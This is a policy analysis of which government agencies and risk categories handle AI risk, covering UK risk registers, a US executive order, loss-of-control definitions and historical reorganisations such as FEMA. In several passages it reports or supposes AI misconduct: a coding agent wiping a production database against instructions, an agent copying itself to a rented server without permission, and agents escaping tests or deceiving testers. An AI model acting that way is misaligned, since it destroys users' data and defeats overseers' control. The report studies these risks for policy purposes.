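# Which government category AI risk is placed in, and what that changes

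## How a government places a risk in a category

A risk category is the class of danger under which a government handles a risk, and the agency, the statute and the tools follow from it. Contaminated food goes to a food regulator, a bomb threat to the police and the interior ministry, and a faulty toaster to the agency that checks consumer goods. Risks from artificial intelligence have no settled category. They range from AI-assisted fraud and cyber attacks to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction. Governments have put some or all of them under emergency management, national security, product safety and consumer protection, licensing, workplace safety, science ministries and the prime minister's office. Some people who work on AI policy think the category shapes everything a government then does, while others think that powers, money and the wording of statutes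 matter more.

### Four acts of placement

A government can place a risk in a category by naming a lead department, entering the risk in a register, writing a duty into a statute, or creating, moving or renaming a unit. It can do any of these without the others.

A lead department is the ministry or agency responsible for a risk from its first sign to the end of the recovery. In Britain, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, decides who leads. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) lists the lead department's duties: anticipating the risk, assessing it, preventing or reducing it, preparing for it with regular exercises, and leading the response and recovery. The role usually goes to the department that already makes policy in the area, so the Treasury leads on disruption to financial services.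 The role involves coordination work but gives the department no new power over anyone outside government.

The British list, dated August 2023, has 46 types of emergency and none for AI, though the government withheld a few types on national security grounds. The nearest heading is disruption to critical sectors, which includes cyber attacks and major software failures. Which department leads the response depends on the sector disrupted, so the energy department would handle a power cut caused by an AI system as it would any other power cut. If no department is clearly in the lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which should be, and coordinates the response until that is decided.

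A risk register is a government's list of serious risks, each scored for likelihood and impact. The 2026 British register has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), planners assess each risk using a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Panels of outside experts challenge these scenarios. Planners score likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for malicious acts because malicious threats change faster. They score impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and international order. The government treats AI separately as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that does damage gradually.

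Neither of these acts binds a company, but a statute can. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to the state.

A president or minister can give an agency a mandate without a statute. A mandate is what a law or a minister instructs and empowers an agency to do, but the instruction can come without the power. For example, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), in June 2026. It instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly withholds authority for any mandatory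 licensing, preclearance or permit. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Reorganisation is the quickest of the four acts because it often needs no legislation. In July 2026 the British prime minister moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, into the Cabinet Office, according to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

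The American counterpart of that institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and was formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era of super intelligence. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its tasks hardly changed. The U.S. Department of Commerce had described the old centre as industry's primary point of contact in government, working through voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page has almost the same text, with "SI" in place of "AI". The reporting line did change,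 though the new name doesn't reflect this. Staff now report to the White House, the centre has no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). An agency's reporting line is therefore a better guide than its name to where a government has placed a risk.

### Frontier models, incidents and near misses

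A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition and have chosen different ones. California counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25. Under the American order, which has no computing threshold, the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but hard to control could therefore meet California's definition but not the federal one.

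*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An AI agent deleting a hospital's records would be an incident, or a near miss if the agent tried but lacked permission. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but few governments can yet do the same for AI. Of the 24 countries the report examined, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it would have missed any confidential channels.

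### Loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ enough to change which events count. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments back, uses a narrower definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

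Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, apply both wordings to a real case in which a coding agent wiped an entire production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The case fits the European wording because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it does not fit the other wording because regaining control was simple.

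A US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss of control broadly. Meeting any one of seven tests is enough, including that the system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which on a plain reading covers a chatbot that replies in English when asked for French. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets a much stricter test, that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted outcome. Writers also disagree about how capable the system has to be. Some have only superintelligence in mind, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Older industries offer little help in settling the definition, since in nuclear regulation the phrase can mean a runaway chain reaction or a mislaid radioactive source.

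Stix and colleagues therefore turned from definitions to scenarios, reviewing 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario if it explained in detail how an AI system could cause an outcome. Forty scenarios fit at least one of four definitions (those in the EU code, the safety report and the Senate bill, plus one from an expert statement issued in Singapore). Of those, 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two concern critical infrastructure and two concern engineered pandemics. The other four are a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

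From this the researchers derived three degrees of loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm but stays below about $1.4 billion in losses. The figure is the highest economic threshold for a national-level event in a 2011 US government risk assessment, which they adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
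- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example.

The vocabulary is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers plot the scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but they use the same dollar estimate for both, so each point reflects only one measurement. The least costly scenario comes to about $30 billion, more than twenty times the threshold, so none of the 12 is an example of a deviation. The researchers also concede that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is easy to calculate, and they left out human disempowerment as too uncertain. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which summarizes the work, describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp", and it seems best used that way.

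Here, loss of control means a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Because of the word "readily", this definition excludes the wiped database but includes a system that people could shut down eventually and with great difficulty, which the "no clear path" wording might exclude.

### Who holds AI risk in December 2026

Few governments have given all AI risk to one body, so the table shows the body with the main responsibility and the act that assigned it. The entries for the UK and the US federal government reflect the 2026 changes. The other five show the body that the founding law or rule put in charge, though later reorganisations may have moved some of the work.

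| Jurisdiction | Main holder | Act of placement |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office, which holds AI strategy and the AI Security Institute | Reorganisation, July 2026 |
| US federal government | No single holder: NSA designates frontier models; Treasury, NSA and CISA design the voluntary framework; CAISSI runs unclassified tests | Executive Order 14409, June 2026; CAISSI by departmental mandate |
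| California | Office of Emergency Services for incident reports; attorney general for enforcement | Senate Bill 53, 2025 |
| European Union | European Commission, through its AI Office, for general-purpose models; mainly national authorities for other AI systems | AI Act, 2024 |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China, alongside other ministries | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act, in force from January 2026 |
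| Japan | AI Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet, under the prime minister | AI Promotion Act, 2025 |

Being responsible for AI policy is different from leading the response to an AI emergency. The AI Security Institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is research. In Washington, influence has shifted towards the intelligence agencies. The NSA has a key role in the voluntary testing programme and would like access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

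### Four questions, tried on a flood

A category's name in a table reveals little about what the category does. Comparing categories requires asking what counts as harm, what event triggers action, who has a duty to act, and what the agency can require others to do. Flooding in England is a good example because the answers are old and familiar.

Flooding does physical harm that can mostly be counted, such as deaths, wrecked homes and lost services. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, estimates that 6.3 million properties are at risk and that climate change could raise the number to 8 million by 2050. The UK Government uses these figures in its guide to the register.

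The event that triggers a flood is equally clear. A river overflows, a storm drives the sea inland, groundwater rises, or rain overwhelms the drains. In the reasonable worst case for river flooding, a flood lasts two weeks in a large urban area, and electricity and telecommunications are out for several weeks. Forecasters can often predict a flood, and nobody disputes afterwards that it happened.

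The duties fall almost entirely on public bodies, while businesses and households get advice. The environment department leads on assessing, preventing and responding to the risk, and the housing ministry takes over for recovery. The UK Government says it divides the work this way because each phase needs different skills. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, the emergency services and the Environment Agency to assess risks and make plans.

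The strongest power to compel people applies well before a flood. Anyone who wants to build on or near a main river generally needs a permit from the Environment Agency, and building without one is an offence. This is a form of licensing, though most people would class flooding as an emergency, so a government can use tools from several categories to manage one risk.

It is much harder to settle who owes the duty for AI than for floods. Because nobody causes a flood, governments naturally gave the duties to those who prepare for it and clean up after it. A frontier model has a developer who trains it, tests it and chooses when to release it. If a government handles AI the way it handles floods, it will give work to ministries and councils, and the developer will have no duties unless a statute adds one, as California's does.

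## Why the choice of agency could change what a government does

The argument that placement matters has three premises: an agency counts the harms that its statute names and that its staff have learned to look for, its statute determines which tools it can use, and most of its attention and money go to its core mission. If all three are true, two agencies given the same hazard will measure it differently and respond to it differently.

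The choice of agency could determine whether a government records an AI incident, even if every agency does its job properly. Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto a rented server without permission and harms nobody. A cyber security agency would look for unauthorised access, probably find it, and record the event. A consumer safety agency would look for an injured customer and find none. An emergency office might not open a file, because no essential service had failed.

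Most of the evidence for the argument comes from older fields such as forestry, fisheries and disaster relief, and some of it is weaker than it first looks.

### Goals that are hard to measure

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, uses the economics of delegation to explain why an agency with several goals neglects some of them. A principal, which for American agencies is mainly Congress, gives tasks to an agent and rewards or punishes the agent according to the results the principal can observe. Tasks are complements if effort on one makes the others easier, and substitutes if it makes them harder. Some tasks are also easier to measure than others. The theory predicts that an agency will do too little about a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with goals that are easy to measure.

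The US Forest Service, for example, has to supply timber and protect wildlife. Logs are easy to count, but a rare animal may hide so well that biologists can't tell how many are left. Some observers accuse the service of favouring timber, as the theory would predict.

This can happen even when officials want exactly what Congress wants. As long as Congress can't be sure that they do, it will judge them on what it can measure, which gives them a reason to concentrate on the work that can be measured. They could avoid this by inventing better measures, but Biber thinks they often won't, because an agency's mission, its habits and the professional training of its staff get in the way.

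*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) supports him with data on a broad set of US federal agencies. Those with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to need conflicting stances towards the people or firms they dealt with. An agency that both promotes and regulates an industry is a familiar example. However, the formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows that one organisation with competing missions can do better than two separate ones if the underlying work needs coordination.

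Preventing loss of control looks like the kind of goal that agencies neglect, because it is hard to define and measure, and pursuing it may delay models that a government wants. But Biber's theory predicts that almost any agency with a more easily measured goal would neglect it, so moving the problem from one busy agency to another might achieve little.

### Powers on paper and in use

An agency's tools depend on its statutes, since it can't order a recall or refuse a licence unless the law allows it. The choice of agency also affects how officials read the law. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006) that politicians fight over the structure of government because it shapes how agencies interpret their legal duties. When they wrote, American courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so choosing the agency often meant choosing the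 interpretation. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, which weakens the argument, although agencies still have considerable choice about which cases to pursue.

An agency can also have a power and hardly use it. The rate at which the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms inspected licensed gun dealers fell from 54.7% in 1969 to 4.8% in 1998, according to *Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007). Lawmakers had pressed the bureau to do more criminal investigation without giving it matching resources. The bureau was part of the Treasury throughout, so the decline is better evidence that staff and budgets matter than that placement does.

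### The Department of Homeland Security

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States merged 22 existing agencies into a new Department of Homeland Security, the largest modern case of agencies changing category. They included the Coast Guard, the customs service, an animal disease laboratory and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and many had little to do with terrorism. President George W. Bush first opposed creating the department, then proposed a far larger one than anyone else had.

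Cohen and colleagues offer a political explanation. The president gave the agencies new security duties without promising them larger budgets, which forced them to take resources from their older duties. The researchers argue that he did this partly to advance domestic priorities unrelated to security, and that security itself suffered. Their evidence on motive is circumstantial, and they leave open how far the White House meant to weaken the older duties. They have stronger evidence that legislators and agency staff saw the danger at the time.

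In the two years before the attacks, the Coast Guard spent 62% of its operational hours on missions outside homeland security. Cuéllar reports that by 2005 its security hours had grown by 1,200%, while annual spending on environmental protection had fallen from over $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million. Across the whole department, the share of resources going to non-security missions fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006, according to the department's own figures.

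The Coast Guard's way of measuring success could have hidden some of the damage. It tracked the percentage of fishermen who obeyed the rules, counting only those on boats its crews had boarded. With fewer boardings, the score could go up while illegal fishing increased.

However, these declines began before the Coast Guard joined the department in March 2003. By then, the hours that its vessels and aircraft spent on environmental protection had fallen by 64%, and the hours spent on marine safety by 43%. The Coast Guard issued about 3.8 safety or environmental rules a year in the last six years of the Clinton administration, 2.6 a year in the first two Bush years and 2 a year after it joined the department, so two-thirds of the drop in rulemaking came before the move. Cuéllar thinks the move cemented a change of priorities that had already begun, and his figures fit that better than the idea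 that the move started it.

### What happened to FEMA

President Carter created FEMA in 1979 by combining existing disaster organisations. According to a Hoover Institution account, the merger was messy but improved disaster response because states, the National Guard and the White House now had a single agency to deal with. Perrow (2005), in *Using Organizations*, describes how the agency turned to counter-terrorism under President Reagan and its work on natural disasters suffered. President Clinton repaired the agency, but after 2001 counter-terrorism again reduced its budget and skills for disaster work. Perrow published this in August 2005, the month Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans. FEMA's response to the hurricane became a national scandal.

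FEMA's place in Homeland Security doesn't fully explain how it performed in 2005. Its priorities had already changed twice under Reagan and Clinton, when it was an independent agency. The Coast Guard was also part of Homeland Security in 2005, but it performed very differently from FEMA in New Orleans, rescuing nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded there.

*The Political Economy of FEMA* has a narrower finding that is easier to trust. Before the merger, states with members on FEMA's congressional oversight committees received more disaster money. Between the merger and Katrina that advantage disappeared, although states that mattered politically to the president still had more disaster declarations. The Mercatus Center, which published a policy version of the study, attributes the change to extra layers of bureaucracy and overlapping oversight. Moving FEMA therefore changed who could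 influence it, but the study doesn't show that FEMA began to count different harms.

The dispute continues. House Transportation Committee Democrats' *Stretched Thin* (2026) accuses Homeland Security of diverting FEMA's resources to immigration enforcement. The document is partisan, but Perrow made the same complaint about counter-terrorism.

### Covid-19 as a test

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the public inquiry Hallett chairs into the Covid-19 pandemic, found that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", even though it had done much of what a government is supposed to do about one. Before 2020, the health department was the lead department, the risk was at the top of the national register, and there was a written strategy.

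British risk assessments had two entries for infectious disease in humans. One was an influenza pandemic, with up to 820,000 deaths in the 2019 version. The other was a new disease other than influenza, which planners based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003 and expected to kill about 200 people. Neither entry covered a disease like Covid-19, which was new, was not influenza, and could spread across the whole country.

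The choice of scenario led planners to treat widespread illness and death as inevitable. They prepared to cope with them and gave little thought to stopping the spread. A senior official whose job included pandemic preparedness told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. Other officials had a programme for containing rare, dangerous diseases, but too little thought went into whether its methods would help in a pandemic.

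This is good evidence that categories matter, but weaker evidence that the choice of department does. Experts throughout the Western world ranked influenza as the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. She blames the health department for relying on SARS alone, but the unit that ran the national risk assessment was in the Cabinet Office. The unit's former director told the inquiry that it didn't have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios, and putting the centre of government in charge would not by itself have fixed that.

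Hallett criticised the lead-department model because the lead department lacks the authority to settle disputes with other departments. If the health department had wanted health facilities at the border, for example, it would have needed the Home Office to build them. If it had wanted support for businesses, the Treasury might have objected to the cost. An internal government review in 2022 had already found that the model "can stall" in a new kind of crisis that fits no single department. Departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility, and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. Hallett recommended abolishing the model for emergencies that affect the whole of society and having the Cabinet Office lead the preparations.

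In its reply, the UK Government (2025) refused to give up lead departments, even for catastrophic risks, but accepted a larger role for the Cabinet Office, including leading the response to a catastrophe. It argued that the department with day-to-day responsibility for a risk understands it best and has the best relationships with the people involved. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* described this as a rejection of the proposal. Hallett restated her criticism in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). In a later update, the UK Government held its position and warned that duplicating departments' work at the centre of government would cause confusion.

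Both sides assume that placement matters, but they disagree about whether authority or expertise is harder to do without. Evidence from the pandemic can't settle this, because Britain has never prepared for a pandemic with the Cabinet Office in the lead.

### Is placement a cause or an effect?

A sceptic could accept this history and still argue that placement has little effect, because governments may pick the agency that suits what they already intend. In the late 1930s, for example, President Roosevelt wanted a stronger Public Health Service, but Congress was blocking him. He sought to move the service from the Treasury, where health was among the lowest priorities, to a new body that would support its work. If the service then did more for public health, the president's support might explain the change just as well as the new location does.

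Political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a more general model in 1993. They called the way people understand a problem its "policy image" and the institution that handles it a "venue". While a problem looks technical, few outsiders take an interest and a small group of specialists keeps control. If people come to see it as a public danger, other ministries, committees and courts claim a share of that control, and their involvement changes the image again. *Nuclear Energy* (2006) applied the model to fifty years of civilian nuclear power in Britain and found some support for it and some weaknesses in it.

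If they are right, it may be impossible to say whether the image of the danger or the choice of agency came first. Under the American order of June 2026, the NSA selects models by their hacking ability. Officials may define the danger as a cyber danger because the NSA is involved, or they may have involved the NSA because they already saw it that way. The order is consistent with both explanations.

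Cohen and colleagues argue that politicians would be unlikely to fight so hard over structure if it had no consequences. This is only a partial answer to the sceptic, because politicians also reorganise agencies to look as if they are dealing with a problem. A better answer is that placement can outlast the intentions behind it. When a president who put AI under an intelligence agency leaves office, the agency's staff, secrecy rules and working habits will still be there.

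The more damaging objection is that the agencies neglected their older duties because they had more work than they could pay for, and would have done so in any department. The gun-dealer inspections collapsed without a move, and much of the Coast Guard's decline came before it moved. Congress's auditors warned that the Homeland Security merger would have a chance to succeed only with substantial budget increases, while the White House insisted that it should cost nothing extra. But even if budgets forced the cuts, placement may explain which duties were cut, because managers still had to choose. Managers in Homeland Security knew that people would judge them mainly on terrorism, so fisheries and pollution were obvious candidates.

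Another problem for the argument is that a legislature can name a harm in a statute and require any agency to deal with it. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires every federal agency, whatever its main job, to consider the environmental effects of its actions. Courts can hold an agency to its statute even when its leaders would prefer something else. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the Reagan administration had acted unlawfully when it scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars.

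Writing a goal into law doesn't always protect it, though. When Congress moved the Coast Guard, it wrote protections for the older missions into the Homeland Security Act, but the same law let the department's leaders redirect the agency's work. Whether the wording works seems to depend on whether anyone outside the agency can enforce it. Biber gives the example of the Endangered Species Act, which requires other agencies to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before they act and lets citizens sue if they don't. He thinks such arrangements can secure at least a minimum of attention to a neglected goal, but that they also bring delay and litigation. A law that names loss of control over AI could therefore matter a great deal in an unsympathetic agency, if another body could check the agency's work.

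### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful case would be an agency that moved while its statute, budget and leadership stayed the same. If its inspections or the incidents it chose to record then changed, and that change was not already under way, placement would be the likely cause. Real moves rarely meet these conditions. CAISI, the American testing centre, has been silent since its staff began reporting to the White House. This looks like an effect of placement, but the lack of a permanent leader could also explain it.

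Hazards that change agencies in a merger for unrelated reasons are good tests of whether placement itself matters, because nobody chose the new agency with them in mind. The Coast Guard's fisheries protection work may not be such a case. Cohen and colleagues argue that the White House wanted to weaken such work, and if they are right, the move was deliberate and is much weaker evidence about the effect of placement.

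The effect of budgets is easier to test. A government could give an agency more money for a neglected duty without moving that duty elsewhere. If the agency then performs the duty better, resources were the main problem. If managers spend the money on their core mission anyway, the sceptics' case is weaker.

The European Union may provide the best comparison for AI. Its AI Act applies in every member state, but national governments choose many of the authorities that enforce it, so different kinds of regulator will work from the same text. A data protection authority and a product safety authority with similar staff and budgets should open different kinds of case if placement matters, and similar kinds if the law's wording matters more. Researchers would also need to know what each government wanted before it chose its authorities, because the choices were not random.

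## National risk registers: sudden event or long-term problem

British planners sort national risks into acute and chronic before scoring them. An acute risk is a discrete, time-limited event, such as a major fire, flood or terrorist attack, that calls for an emergency response. A chronic risk causes damage gradually over many years. In its guide to the July 2026 register, the UK Government lists AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance as examples of chronic risks.

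When a risk is labelled acute, planners write a scenario and score it, so that anyone preparing for emergencies can compare it with risks such as floods and power cuts. When it is labelled chronic, they describe trends and possible futures but don't score it. Loss of control of AI could fall under either label, depending on whether it happens suddenly or gradually.

### How planners score an acute risk

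Each acute entry starts from a reasonable worst-case scenario. In the scenario for "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has yet identified, up to half the population falls ill. Planners then score each scenario's likelihood and impact from one to five.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
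| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The period is five years, or two for malicious acts. The impact score is based on the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions, so an event that killed few people could still score highly if it did enough damage to the economy or essential services.

Planners rate the impact of a cyber attack on a water company as moderate, the middle of the scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* explains that this means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Planners put the likelihood of such an attack at 5% to 25%. Disease X is in the same likelihood band, but they rate its impact as catastrophic.

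The top impact level, five, has no upper limit. A national power cut and disease X both score five, and human extinction, which appears in some loss-of-control scenarios, couldn't score higher. The scale works well for ranking emergencies that a country would recover from, but it can't distinguish them from an emergency that makes recovery impossible.

### One risk with two scores

The period over which a risk is assessed can change its score even if the estimated yearly chance stays the same. Suppose, using an invented figure, that planners agreed on a 0.5% chance each year that an AI system would act outside human direction and shut down a national payments network. If that chance is constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*.

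Over five years that comes to about 2.5%, which scores three. Over two years it is just under 1%, which scores two. Calling the event malicious would therefore lower its likelihood score. The table repeats the calculation for other yearly chances.

| Yearly chance | Over five years | Score if not malicious | Over two years | Score if malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 3 | 0.6% | 2 |
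| 0.5% | 2.5% | 3 | Just under 1% | 2 |
| 0.7% | 3.5% | 3 | 1.4% | 3 |
| 2% | 9.6% | 4 | 4.0% | 3 |

The label can move a score by at most one level, because each boundary between bands is about five times the one below it, while one period is only two and a half times as long as the other. For a risk with a 0.7% chance of happening each year, the label doesn't change the score.

The right period is obvious for a flood or a bomb, but less obvious for loss of control, which can be harder to classify as accidental or malicious. If an AI agent escaped from a badly configured test, planners would probably call it an accident. If criminals had first removed the agent's safeguards, planners would probably call the escape malicious. If the agent had deceived its testers to get out, planners would have to decide whether only humans can act maliciously.

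The government uses the shorter period because some risks change quickly, and AI does so whether or not anyone means harm. Since late 2024, the longest cyber task that a frontier model can be relied on to finish has doubled in length every five months, the minister for AI told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). If that pace held, a five-year period would contain twelve doublings. A single probability would have to cover systems with very different abilities, and the constant yearly chance in the example would be a poor assumption. Two years therefore seems the better choice for AI even when there is no attacker.

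### AI's entry, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register* was the first to list AI as a chronic risk. The label did not fully fit, because the entry described effects "spanning chronic and acute", as Tech Monitor reported at the time. Its examples were more harmful misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness, neither of which involves a system acting outside human direction.

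In July 2025 the UK government published a separate document on chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It covers 26 risks in seven themes and lists AI under technology and cyber security, alongside cyber threats and the dominance of large technology companies. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which wrote it, considered the usual assessment of probability and impact "less effective" for such widespread, long-lasting problems. They reviewed the literature and asked experts to challenge it, used workshops and existing government scenarios to explore possible futures, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

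The analysis also explains how an organisation can run its own workshop. Participants pick several chronic risks, write short scenarios that combine them, choose the most challenging one, and trace its consequences over 20 years or more. In the example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, and firms can't find enough skilled people to defend themselves. The exercise is sensible for a company planning its recruitment. But people direct the AI throughout the example, so the exercise wouldn't help anyone prepare for loss of control.

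The mitigations in the document are examples, and the government warns that they may not represent current policy, so it is hard to tell what anyone is doing about a given risk. In April 2026, four MPs (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asked the government to give Parliament and the public its analysis for managing the chronic technology risks, including AI.

The July 2026 register has 95 entries, up from 89 the year before, according to the BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). The new entries include cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems, as well as "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. Other additions include interference in democracy and accidental damage to the gas network.

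None of the additions described in the government's guide is a loss-of-control scenario, nor is any of the risks the government ranks as most significant. The register could still include one, because the guide doesn't describe all 95 entries. The classified National Security Risk Assessment could also include one. According to the page for the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the register is the public version of that assessment, and the government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version.

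AI does affect the acute entries indirectly. Whenever the government updates the register, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks could cause it or make it worse. For cyber attacks, the guide notes that AI can make attacks faster and easier to launch. This process works well when someone uses AI as a tool, because an official is already responsible for considering that person. It works less well for an AI system that acts on its own, because the official responsible for cyber attacks would naturally start by considering human attackers.

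### The AI Risk Register

In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the national risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not answer yes or no. He said that the government kept all entries under review, that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI Risk Register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

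So the government had written scenarios for loss of control, but outside the register that emergency planners use. The separate register of AI risks dates from 2023. Vallance (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributed it to the Central AI Risk Function, a new unit of policymakers and AI experts in DSIT. According to a February 2024 answer on the parliamentary record site Parallel Parliament, it lists individual AI risks with their likelihood and impact.

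That description complicates the argument that AI risks can't be scored, because one part of government was assigning likelihoods to them while another was explaining why probabilities suit chronic risks badly. It is unknown whether the loss-of-control scenarios have scores, and officials may have little confidence in the numbers.

The AI Risk Register doesn't appear to be public. In 2024 the previous government said that it had committed to publishing it and would start that spring, according to a later answer on Parallel Parliament. By December, under a new government, Vallance said only that ministers were considering how best to engage the public on AI risks. Some specialist registers are public, such as the UK government's *Health security risk assessment* (2025), which sets out reasonable worst-case scenarios for acute health risks over five years.

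Parliament recorded the MP's question to the Cabinet Office on the same day as two others to DSIT. One of those asked how the department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that many experts took the possibility seriously, that the AI Security Institute was studying it, and that a consortium was distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to human goals. He gave no definition and didn't say whether departments shared one.

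The other question was what mechanisms coordinated preparations across government. Narayan gave the same answer, word for word, and named no mechanism. He had used nearly the same words in December 2025, when an MP asked about autonomous systems that might evade human control (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Bhatti (2024) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Central AI Risk Function identified an owner for each risk across government, while DSIT handled measures that cut across departments. This arrangement, if it was ever followed in practice, may have lapsed by 2026, or the person drafting the reply may have reused an old text. Ministers often give stock answers, so their replies are poor evidence of what officials were doing in private, but better evidence that departments had no agreed definition they were willing to publish.

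In October 2026, three months after AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, the department's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) briefly defined loss-of-control risk as the risk that "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Under that wording, an agent that hid its actions for an hour would count as a loss of control even if its operator could then switch it off at once.

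### Reasons to call it chronic

To write a reasonable worst case, planners have to agree which extremes to leave out. For river floods, they can look at past floods. For loss of control, some experts consider human extinction a realistic outcome, while others would exclude it immediately. The choice affects the scores for both impact and likelihood, since a milder scenario does less harm but is usually more likely. A badly chosen scenario can also mislead everyone who relies on it, as the influenza scenario did before Covid-19.

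There is also no agreed probability. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter by the AI Security Institute. The institute believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but it remained "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The House of Lords Library also calls both the likelihood and the impact uncertain. If planners chose a number anyway, it would appear in the same chart as flood estimates and look equally reliable.

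Many of AI's effects, such as misinformation and lost competitiveness, build up over years. An emergency response would do little about these two problems, and long-range scenarios suit them better. In July 2026, the Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios that departments can use to test whether their policies would hold up in different futures (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*).

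Officials could also argue that a separate acute entry is unnecessary because the government prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or an AI agent cut the power.

### Reasons to add an acute entry

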